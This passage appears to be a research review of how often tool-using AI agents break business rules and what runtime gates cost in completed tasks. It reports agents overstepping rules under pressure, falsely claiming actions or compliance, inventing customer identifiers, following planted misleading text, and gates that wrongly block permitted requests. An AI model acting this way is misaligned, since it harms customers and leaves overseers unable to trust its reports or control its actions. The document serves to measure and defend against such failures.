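Expert review was part of specification mining from the start. Ammons and colleagues looked for a rule about copying and pasting between programs on Unix computers. They did not find it when they mined traces from all the programs together, because several programs broke it. An expert then started with a rule mined from a single program and checked 16 programs against it one at a time. If a program's trace did not fit the current rule, the expert decided whether the rule was too narrow or the program was at fault. The final rule, expressed as an automaton, closely matched the written standard. Five programs violated it, two because of bugs and three because they used the mechanism for a legitimate purpose that the standard did not cover.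 The expert still had to inspect 12 of the 16 traces, which limited how much work the method saved.

A program can construct informative traces and ask a person about them instead of waiting for them to occur. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that keeps a list of all LTLf formulas up to a certain size that fit the answers so far. The program picks two of these formulas, constructs a trace that satisfies only one of them, and asks whether the trace is acceptable. It then removes every formula that contradicts the answer.

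Runs A to D fit both R1 and the stricter rule that every run must start with `find`. A run that only sends an email about opening hours fits R1 but breaks the stricter rule, so if the shop's manager accepts that run, the stricter rule is eliminated. In tests with 36 target formulas, the program found every target when it compared all the remaining candidates. It started with ten labeled traces and needed fewer than seven questions on average after that. A simulated teacher answered the questions and always labeled traces correctly, whereas a manager who mislabeled one trace would eliminate the right formula.

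Some questions can't be answered correctly until the trace contains more data. If the manager were asked about the unrecorded run with two refunds, they would want to know whether both were for the same item, and the event names don't show that.

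## How often agents break the rules

Logs of past runs contain violations as well as good behavior, so anyone who learns rules from them needs to know how common violations are. Published violation rates range from under 1% to about 90%. Some of this spread comes from differences in models and tasks, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers count.

### Four ways to count

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 customer requests and runs each request five times, for a total of 500 runs. Each run has ten tool calls, so there are 5,000 calls in all. For every request, the agent makes one forbidden call in one of the five runs. The shop's tools reject 80 of these 100 forbidden calls with an error, and the other 20 take effect.

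| Measure | Calculation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that break a rule | 100 / 5,000 | 2% |
| Runs with an attempted violation | 100 / 500 | 20% |
| Runs in which a violation takes effect | 20 / 500 | 4% |
| Requests with an attempt in at least one of five runs | 100 / 100 | 100% |

These figures support both a salesperson's claim that 98% of the agent's calls follow the rules and a critic's claim that it tried to break a rule on every request. The last row also depends on how the violations are spread across requests. If the agent broke a rule in all five runs of the same 20 requests, the last row would fall to 20% and the others would not change. The shop would probably find that agent easier to fix, because it could reproduce each mistake.

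Benchmarks often report the share of tasks that succeed in all of several runs. If a task succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the chance that *k* of those runs, picked at random, all succeeded is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. For a task that succeeded in four of five runs, this gives 6/10 for two runs and 0 for all five. The benchmark then averages over its tasks. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 29.6% of single runs on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, and in all five runs on 8.0% of them. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, the second figure would be about 0.2%. The model therefore handles a few tasks reliably and many others only occasionally or never.

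An agent can fail a task without breaking any rule, for example by booking the wrong flight, so its failure rate is not its violation rate. Direct counts of violations can also be hard to compare. LeanGuard's count of 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 runs covers only calls that took effect and that the researchers could recognize as forbidden, whereas Kamath and colleagues checked whole runs and found a violation in 29% of GPT-5's airline runs.

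### Skipped lookups

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of which rules agents break. Its full benchmark has 285 tasks in six domains, including the 191 tasks from four domains that were used in MENTOR. One of the other two domains is airline cabin safety, which has a 16,644-word manual and 148 tools.

Each task comes with checks on the trace. Some require a tool call with particular arguments, some forbid one, and some require one call to come before or after another. For example, if an employee asks for a monitor that the company has in stock, the agent must check the inventory before assigning someone to fetch it, and it must not create a purchase order.

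GPT-5.4 wrote these checks. To catch its mistakes, the researchers had it separately write a formal model of the manual that specifies when each tool may run and what it changes. A solver then searched for sequences of up to 16 tool calls on which the checks and the formal model disagreed, such as one that passes every check but orders a monitor already in stock. A language model decided which of the two was wrong and repaired it, for up to five rounds. The benchmark kept 285 of the 703 generated tasks. The remaining conflicts came mainly from ambiguous passages, so the benchmark probably contains fewer ambiguous rules than real manuals do.

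Anand and colleagues ran six small or inexpensive models five times on every task. The retail tasks were among the hardest. The table shows the results for five of the models, where success means passing every check.

| Model | Single run | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 41.8% | 61.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.4% | 54.4% | 24.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.5% | 40.4% | 22.8% |
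| Gemma 4 8B | 28.8% | 47.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.1% | 40.4% | 17.5% |

Of these five models, gpt-oss-20b ranks first on single runs but third on all five runs. The margins of error are around ten points, so neither ranking is certain.

Across all domains and models, the agents failed 10,895 checks:

| Reason for the failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
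| An order rule refers to a call that never happened | 18% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| The agent made none of several acceptable calls | 1% |

The skipped calls were mostly lookups. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item on an order. Qwen3.6, the strongest model overall, made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed, and changed nothing. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 8B read the order and immediately changed it in all five runs. Each of those runs failed the checks for the missing lookups and the check that forbids the change. The percentages count failed checks, so the same behavior can be counted several times.

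An agent that makes no tool calls also fails every check for a required call, though it cannot break R1, which requires a customer lookup before reading an order. On the cabin-safety tasks, 21% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failed runs contained only text. The 58% therefore includes idle agents as well as careless ones, and a gate can restrain only the careless ones.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) found a similar weakness in ten combinations of models and agent software. The models were good at judging whether an action was justified, but did worse when they had to investigate and act themselves. They often acted too early or investigated too little. Some acted even when the researchers withheld the decisive evidence. A customer's conflicting claim influenced the models more than missing evidence did.

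### Why order can look harmless or hard

Ordering errors make up only 2% of MANTRA's failures, but AgentLTL found that agents did worst on the overall order of calls. The results are compatible because the benchmarks classify a skipped call differently.

MANTRA and AgentLTL classify skipped calls differently. Suppose a procedure requires the agent to find the customer, read the order and issue a refund, in that sequence, and the agent skips the first step. MANTRA would record a missing call. If it also had a check that the lookup comes before the refund, that check would fail because the lookup never happened, and the failure would be included in the 18% in the table. MANTRA would count neither failure as an ordering error. In AgentLTL, a rule on the order of all three calls is false if one of them is missing, so the same run counts as an ordering failure. Of the 2,256 order checks that failed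 in MANTRA, 89% referred to a missing call.

The length of the procedure also matters. In MENTOR's MANTRA runs, agents without a gate proposed between 2 and 15 calls per task on average, depending on the model and domain. The small model trained in AgentLTL averaged about 50 calls on that paper's benchmark before training. An agent with an independent 98% chance of getting each step right completes a five-step sequence correctly 90% of the time, but a 50-step sequence only 36% of the time. A rule about two calls, such as R1, doesn't become harder to follow in this way.

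### Scores that miss violations

Two benchmarks with nearly identical names measure compliance in very different ways. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, presented 663 tasks from five domains, including banking and healthcare. A later version, *SOPBench*, has seven domains and more than 900 tests. The agent works in an environment that lets it break the rules, while a second copy enforces them in code. A run passes if it meets three conditions:

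- The agent takes no action whose requirements are unmet.
- The final database matches the one in the copy that enforces the rules.
- The agent makes every required check before it acts.

The third condition catches agents that get the right result by luck. Before booking a driving test, for instance, the agent has to confirm that the applicant is at least 16, is eligible for the test and has chosen a valid time. An agent that books without checking may still leave the database correct.

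In March 2025, GPT-4o passed 69% of SOPBench's tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%, but all three models are now obsolete. *MENTOR* reports that on a smaller set of these tasks, Qwen3.6-27B, an open model running without a gate, succeeded in all five runs on 82% of the bank tasks and 87% of the healthcare tasks. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) raised scores by up to 16 points by rewriting SOPBench's rules as pseudo-code, so a low score may partly reflect badly written rules.

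A separate benchmark, *SOP-Bench* with a hyphen (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), has 2,411 tasks based on procedures that experts wrote for 12 areas of business, from patient intake to aircraft inspection. The main score compares the agent's output with the correct output. Claude 4 Opus succeeded on 72.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63.3%, though both models have since been superseded.

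These scores are doubtful measures of compliance because, as MENTOR reports, the scoring program ignores the arguments of tool calls. The flaw affected both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. In 48% of Llama's "successful" patient-intake runs, the registration contradicted the agent's own lookups. Such scoring could not detect a violation of R2, which restricts where refunds may go, because only the tool call's argument would be wrong.

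Real tools can also carry out a violation without returning an error. The airline tools in τ²-bench, for example, will cancel a reservation that the manual forbids canceling, as long as the request is well formed. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left the database in the wrong final state without an error from any tool. The retail tools check more of the rules, so the same kind of attempt usually produces an error and changes nothing. An agent that is equally likely to attempt a violation in both domains can therefore cause much more damage in the airline domain.

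The 78% includes cases where the agent broke no rule but left the database wrong by forgetting a step or choosing the wrong flight. Adding four gates, each covering one type of rule, raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, which suggests that forbidden changes caused a substantial minority of its failures.

The study also tested GPT-5.2, a stronger model that newer ones have since replaced. It succeeded in 61.2% of runs without gates. In runs with gates, the gates refused at least one call in 43 of 250 (17%). Some of those refusals may have been wrong, so this figure is not the rate at which GPT-5.2 attempted violations. In an audit of refusals from several runs, the cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42.

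Asking the agent whether anything went wrong is unreliable. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), six models treated a tool failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where none existed. The study concerned faulty tools, but an agent has even less reason to suspect a problem when a forbidden call succeeds, because the tool has done what the agent requested.

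### Breaking a rule after reading it

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tests what agents do when they cannot finish a task without breaking a rule. In one of the 97 scenarios, the agent has to pay out a research grant. The payment needs two signatures but has only one, and nobody is available to give the second. The agent can stop and report this, or release the money through an option meant for payments that a bank has returned.

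The researchers put the same rule either in the user's request or in an internal document that the task mentions. They also ran each version with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, the instructions told the agent to keep going until the task was complete, and if it stopped early, the software sent it back to work up to six times. The table shows average violation rates for 12 open models:

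| Location of the rule | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b when the rule was in a document and the agents were under pressure to finish. The scoring code counted a violation only if the protected item changed, so it excluded attempts that a tool rejected.

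In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the rule had appeared in a tool's output before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such runs, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. Agents usually justified the violation by citing the user's goal.

The difference between the two rows may have more than one cause. Lee and colleagues think agents give more weight to rules in their instructions. But the user's request also named the items the rule covered, whereas with the document, the agent had to work them out from what the tools displayed. If Lee and colleagues are right, the shop should put its manual in the system prompt rather than in a file, though the first row shows that this would not prevent every violation.

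These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because every scenario forces the agent to choose between the rule and the task. They do show that understanding the rules better is not enough to prevent violations. A gate could have stopped many of these violations, since the facts it needed, such as the missing signature, were already in the company's systems. Relying on the agents' own reports would have been much less effective. In one sample, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had followed the rules after 12 of 20 violations.

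### Frontier models in October 2026

Unfinished-Bench tested no proprietary models, and most of the other studies used now-outdated models. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on frontier models. Era by Eon is a product that simulates a company's business software, including customer records, support tickets and chat. The researchers ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation.

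Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, 22%, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro at 23% and Gemini 4 Argon at 24%. Kimi K3 had the highest, 55%. The software around the agent blocked every change, but the researchers graded attempted changes as if they had gone through. Each violating run falls into one class:

| Violation | Runs | Share of answered runs |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about an action or a record | 290 | 12.6% |
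| Following misleading text planted in the data | 266 | 11.5% |
| Sending sensitive data to the wrong audience | 249 | 10.8% |
| Promise that no record supports | 93 | 4.0% |
| Action that a stated policy forbids | 13 | 0.6% |
| Refusing a legitimate request | 7 | 0.3% |

In a typical case of a false claim, a user asked the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic that it was up to date. The software returned a message refusing the change, but the agent told the clinic that the record had been updated.

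Only the 13 forbidden actions closely resemble the violations that most gates are built to stop. A gate with a good judge might also stop many of the 249 disclosures, which resemble violations of R5, the rule against private data in outside email. In most tasks, however, the system prompt did not say who was allowed to see which data, so the agents often violated a standard that the researchers considered obvious but that no one had given them. The 40% is therefore not comparable with the share of runs that violate a written manual. It is also higher than one would expect in everyday work, because every task contained something that could lead the agent to a violation.

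The grading also involved judgment. Code flagged suspicious runs and a person decided whether each was a violation, so violations that the code missed were not counted. After seeing a first version of the results, Sadon and colleagues settled some unclear cases, which raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%.

A low violation rate can mean that an agent does very little. Nova Pro had the lowest safe success rate of all the models, completing the task without a violation in only 25% of its answered runs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest, 72%, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 68%. Astra and Opus had the same overall violation rate, but their violations came mostly from different tasks. On refunds and order support, Astra had no violations in 18 runs and Opus had 12. On tasks with confidential fields and planted documents, Astra had 12 violations in 36 runs and Opus had 3. A shop choosing between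 them would need to test both on its own tasks.

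## What strict rules cost in completed tasks

Blocking a forbidden call prevents a violation but leaves the task unfinished. How many tasks an agent completes under a gate depends largely on what the agent does after a refusal. In published results, the effect of gates ranges from clearly fewer completed tasks to clearly more.

### Counting safe successes

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, separate tasks that an agent completed within the rules from those it completed by breaking them. For *n* runs,

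success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ · (1 − Vᵢ)

where Rᵢ is 1 if run *i* ends with the correct result, and Vᵢ is 1 if it contains at least one violation. The difference between the two rates is the share of unsafe successes.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 requests without a gate:

| | No violation | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong result | 10 | 20 |

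The agent's success rate is 70% and its safe success rate is 40%. Suppose the shop adds a gate that blocks every forbidden call. The 50 runs in the right-hand column can raise the safe success rate only if the agent finds a permitted way to finish after a call is blocked. If it never does, the safe success rate stays at 40% and the overall success rate drops from 70% to 40%.

The gate may also block some harmless calls. If false blocks ruin a share *f* of the safe successes, and the agent turns a share *r* of the violating runs into safe successes, the new safe success rate is

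40% · (1 − f) + 50% · r

With f = 10% and r = 5%, this gives 38.5%, which is lower than before, even though the gate stopped every violation.

The chance that a gate misses at least one violation also grows with the number of forbidden calls an agent attempts. If the gate has an independent 94% chance of catching each call, it will catch all of them in a run with ten attempts only 54% of the time.

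### The verifier-tax study

Sah and colleagues tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, three times on each of τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. They compared three setups:

- The model calls tools directly.
- The model plans each step, proposes a call and then reviews its own proposal as a "verifier".
- The verifier also has the domain's rules in its prompt.

If the verifier rejects a call, the model gets the reason and can revise the call. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposed call runs anyway. The verifier in this study is a language-model judge that cannot block calls indefinitely, unlike a program that enforces a formal policy.

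The study's best-known figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, where the verifier intercepted 94.1% of forbidden proposals. Safe success was still close to zero:

| Model and tasks | Success, direct calls | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, direct calls | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
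| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The highest safe success rate in the study was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks with a verifier that lacked the rules. Safe success was just as low or lower without a verifier. Because the agents almost never succeeded safely either way, the experiment doesn't show that a verifier makes capable agents fail.

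The main reason for the low rates was invented data, which appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to identify himself, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The tool accepted this, and the run earned full marks for its final result. The verifier would probably have allowed the lookup, because it was instructed to approve every search for a customer. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects identifiers with no source earlier in the session. Their definition of invented data may be too broad, because read literally it includes an order number that the customer typed. The true safe success rates may therefore be somewhat higher.

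A blocked agent also has to work out which requirement it missed, get the missing information, perhaps from a reluctant customer, and return to the original task before its turns run out. With the rules in the verifier's prompt, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 21% of airline runs and 17% of retail runs that contained a rejection or a tool error. GLM-4-9B succeeded in 24% and 6%.

These rates look less dramatic next to the uninterrupted runs, because the two models failed most of those too. Across both verifier setups, the agents succeeded in 21.3% of uninterrupted runs, 18.7% of runs with only a rejection, 13.1% of runs with only a tool error, and 7.7% of runs with both.

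Dantas and colleagues describe the blocked agents as stuck in a loop, inventing one identifier after another. They suggest, but did not test, that a rejection puts a model in a situation it rarely saw in training, so its mistakes multiply. The study's own counts don't fit this account well. More than 95% of the 2,414 rejection streaks were just one rejection long, and only 28 runs reached the limit of three.

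### Stopping the run after repeated violations

*AgentLTL* compared blocking and stopping using gates that apply formal rules. It tested 12 kinds of procedure, which required between 2 and 50 tool calls, and ran each of the seven models 360 times per setting. The table shows the average compliance score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | No gate | Block and warn | Stop after three |
|---|---|---|---|
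| Gemma 4 26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

The text of *AgentLTL* reports that stopping the agent was the worst setting for four models, but the scores show this for only three: Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6. A forced stop can lower compliance because many of the rules require the agent to make a call, which it can't do once stopped.

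Blocking with a warning raised average compliance from 0.76 to 0.85, but it raised the share of correct answers by only 1.9 percentage points on average. The tools were arithmetic functions, so an interrupted run did no damage. In a shop, a forced stop could come after the agent has canceled a customer's order but before it has placed the replacement.

### Rerunning the agent with the gate on

Ray measured completed tasks directly by running a local 7-billion-parameter model on AgentDojo, 949 times without a gate and 949 times with each of two gates. Each gate used a different language-model judge.

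| | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | none | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lighter gate | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Stricter gate | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

Compared with no gate, the stricter gate prevented 41 successful attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by about 70. The lighter gate reduced it by about 10, but its reduction in attacks could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Whether preventing 41 attacks justifies completing about 70 fewer ordinary tasks depends on what the attacks would have done.

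Measuring the loss in completed tasks requires running the agent with the gate on. Applying the gate to recorded runs and counting the blocks would take much less compute, but a recording doesn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. Here, the stricter gate blocked about four calls in five, but the agent still completed 71% as many tasks as before, so counting every run with a blocked call as a failure would have greatly overestimated the loss.

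Counting blocked attacks can also mislead. Ray reran the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. With the stricter gate, 34 previously successful attacks failed, but 5 previously unsuccessful ones succeeded. With the lighter gate, 29 previously successful attacks failed and 22 previously unsuccessful ones succeeded. After a refusal, the agent took a different path, and some of those paths led to a successful attack that the run without the gate had avoided.

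### Systems that report little or no loss

Several systems described earlier came out much better. The table gives one representative result for each, alongside the studies above.

| System | Agent and tasks | What counts as success | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | correct and no violation | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| *MENTOR*, advice as text | GPT-5.4 mini, airline | every check passed in all five runs | 34% | 61% |
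| LeanGuard with explanations, by Sankar and colleagues | five Qwen models, three domains | correct result | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Sapien, by Tiffany and colleagues | four frontier models, 20 long tasks | correct result | 56% | 54% |
| Verifier with rules, by Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, retail | correct and no violation | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Stricter gate, by Ray | 7-billion-parameter model, AgentDojo | correct result | 25.4% | 18.0% |

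Part of the difference comes from the third column. Turning an unsafe success into an ordinary failure lowers the scores of LeanGuard, Sapien and Ray's gates, but not those of Agent-C and MENTOR.

Kamath and colleagues' figures aren't enough to determine how Agent-C changed the total number of completed tasks. Without the gate, 93.0% of Sonnet's retail runs obeyed the rules and 76.5% were safe successes. At most 7.0% can have succeeded while breaking a rule, so overall success was between 76.5% and 83.5%. It was 80.5% with Agent-C, so the gate may have added up to four points or removed up to three. On the airline tasks, 70.0% of runs without the gate obeyed the rules and 42.0% were safe successes, so overall success was between 42% and 72%, compared with 43.5% with the gate. Most of the violating runs probably failed anyway, because a forbidden change usually leaves the database wrong, but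 the percentages alone can't rule out a substantial loss of completed tasks.

The measured loss in completed tasks depends at least as much on the policy as on the metric. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with permissions that allowed the agent to read data but not to change anything. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom domain, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, success stayed at about 75%. The gate and the models were the same in every domain, so the loss came from the policy, which prohibited changes that the tasks required. The same policy cut the success of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, partly because the agent could do very little.

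Explaining a refusal helps, but only modestly. On the customer-service tasks, LeanGuard blocked 983 calls when it gave no reason and 719 when it named the broken rule and gave a hint. With explanations, the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall success was two percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Sah and colleagues' verifier also gave reasons, but the agents using it still failed most tasks.

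LeanGuard's agents recovered from fewer than one refusal in ten, but overall success hardly changed. Many of the refused calls could not have helped the customer. Of the 1,702 calls blocked in the two LeanGuard settings, 551 did not fit the agent's tool interface, mostly because telecom agents tried to use tools that belong to the customer's device.

Model strength explains agents' success rates better than it explains the effect of adding a gate. On the same retail tasks without a gate, Sonnet 4.5 had a safe success rate of 76.5% and GPT-OSS-20B had one of 0.0%, although the two studies defined violations differently. The effect of adding a gate follows no such pattern. With LeanGuard's explanations, success rose by 4.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and fell by 6.5 points for the 27-billion-parameter one. In AgentLTL, blocking with a warning slightly reduced compliance for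 the two models that had scored highest without a gate. A strong model has fewer violations to correct, so false blocks and distracting warnings may account for more of the gate's total effect.

### False blocks and forbidden tasks

Strict rules can lower the success rate by blocking legitimate requests as well as improper ones. Suppose the shop installs a gate, and its agent then completes ten fewer requests per day. Six of those requests came from customers who were entitled to refunds, and four came from customers who wanted the money sent to somebody else's card. The gate was right to block the four, but the shop should fix the fault that blocked the other six.

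Benchmarks differ in how they score requests that a rule forbids. In τ-bench, the correct outcome may be a refusal. One of Sah and colleagues' simulated customers insisted that he had booked a flight ten hours earlier and wanted a full refund. The record showed a non-refundable ticket that was more than a day old. The verifier blocked the cancellation, the agent explained the rule and passed the customer to a human, and the run counted as a success. A benchmark that rewarded only completed cancellations would have counted the same conversation as a failure caused by the verifier.

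Xiao and colleagues avoided this confusion in their tests of ContrAgent by reporting results on permitted and forbidden tasks separately. Nearly all of the gate's effect was on the forbidden tasks.

Another approach is to review the refusals. The benchmark's manual would have allowed at least 164 of LeanGuard's 1,702 blocked calls (about 10%), which broke only rules stricter than the manual's. Such a review also exposed the faulty baggage gate in *Reason Less, Verify More*. A single success rate for all the gates would have hidden that fault.

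A rule that sounds cautious can also cause false blocks. For example, a gate might refuse any refund if the order's record has changed since the agent read it, even when the only change was a corrected typo in the delivery address and the refund is still right. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tests for this by pairing changes that invalidate an agent's action with changes that don't, and reports the share of harmless actions blocked.

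Some blocks increase the number of completed tasks, as in *Reason Less, Verify More*. If an agent cancels a reservation it should have changed, the mistake may be impossible to undo, in which case the task fails. A gate that stops the cancellation gives the agent another chance to make the right change.

### Delay and money

The "tax" that Sah and colleagues measured most clearly was extra computation. On the airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B used an average of 32,500 tokens per run when it called tools directly and 90,100 with planning and the verifier that had the rules. Model calls rose from 11.6 to 25.0. Across all models and tasks, the two verifier setups used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as direct calls. Most of the extra tokens went to planning and reviewing every step, whether or not the verifier rejected anything.

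A gate can avoid much of this overhead by calling a model less often. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses its language-model verifier only for calls that change data, so lookups need no extra model call. The shop couldn't use this shortcut for R1, because looking up a stranger's order already violates that rule.

MENTOR uses ordinary code to make decisions and a model only to turn text into structured data. With GPT-4.1, this cost 0.3 to 1.2 cents per test case and added negligible delay. At that price, a shop with 1,000 conversations a day would pay $3 to $12 a day. The researchers translated each manual once, using a $100-a-month Claude subscription. Sapien has to write a new policy for every task, which added about two minutes to long tasks on average.

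Staff time could easily cost more than any of this. The benchmark counts the transfer in the flight example as a success, but the airline still has to pay the person who takes over the conversation.

Published measurements of delay are incomplete. Dantas and colleagues found that only one of six runtime systems in their review gave its overhead in milliseconds. None of the studies they included reported the effect on total time per task.

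### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded nine principal claims from the literature with GRADE, a method from medicine for rating how far to trust a body of evidence. Each claim started at "High" and lost one level for each of four problems:

- limitations in the studies, such as unreleased code or no measure of variation between runs
- conflicting results
- test conditions far from real use
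- imprecision, for instance because only one study supports the claim

Seven of the nine claims have a final rating of "Very Low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the claims that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains and that it reduces the safe success rate. The two claims rated "Moderate" concern agents' scores on a safety benchmark and the syntax of translated formulas, so neither addresses how much a gate reduces task completion.

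The claim about safe success was downgraded three levels because it rests on one study, which used one benchmark and gave no confidence interval for its main figures. More fundamentally, Sah and colleagues' results don't support the claim as worded, since safe success with the verifier was equal to or higher than without it in every comparison.

Dantas and colleagues were also lenient in starting every claim at "High", whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". They chose the higher rating because benchmarks have fixed tasks and automatic scoring. They could not check for publication bias, so unpublished failures may be missing from the evidence. Their systematic search ended in May 2026, before the papers on LeanGuard, MENTOR and Sapien appeared. To raise the ratings, they recommend that researchers release their code and test settings, report confidence intervals over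 repeated runs, and have several laboratories run the same tasks in environments closer to real deployments.
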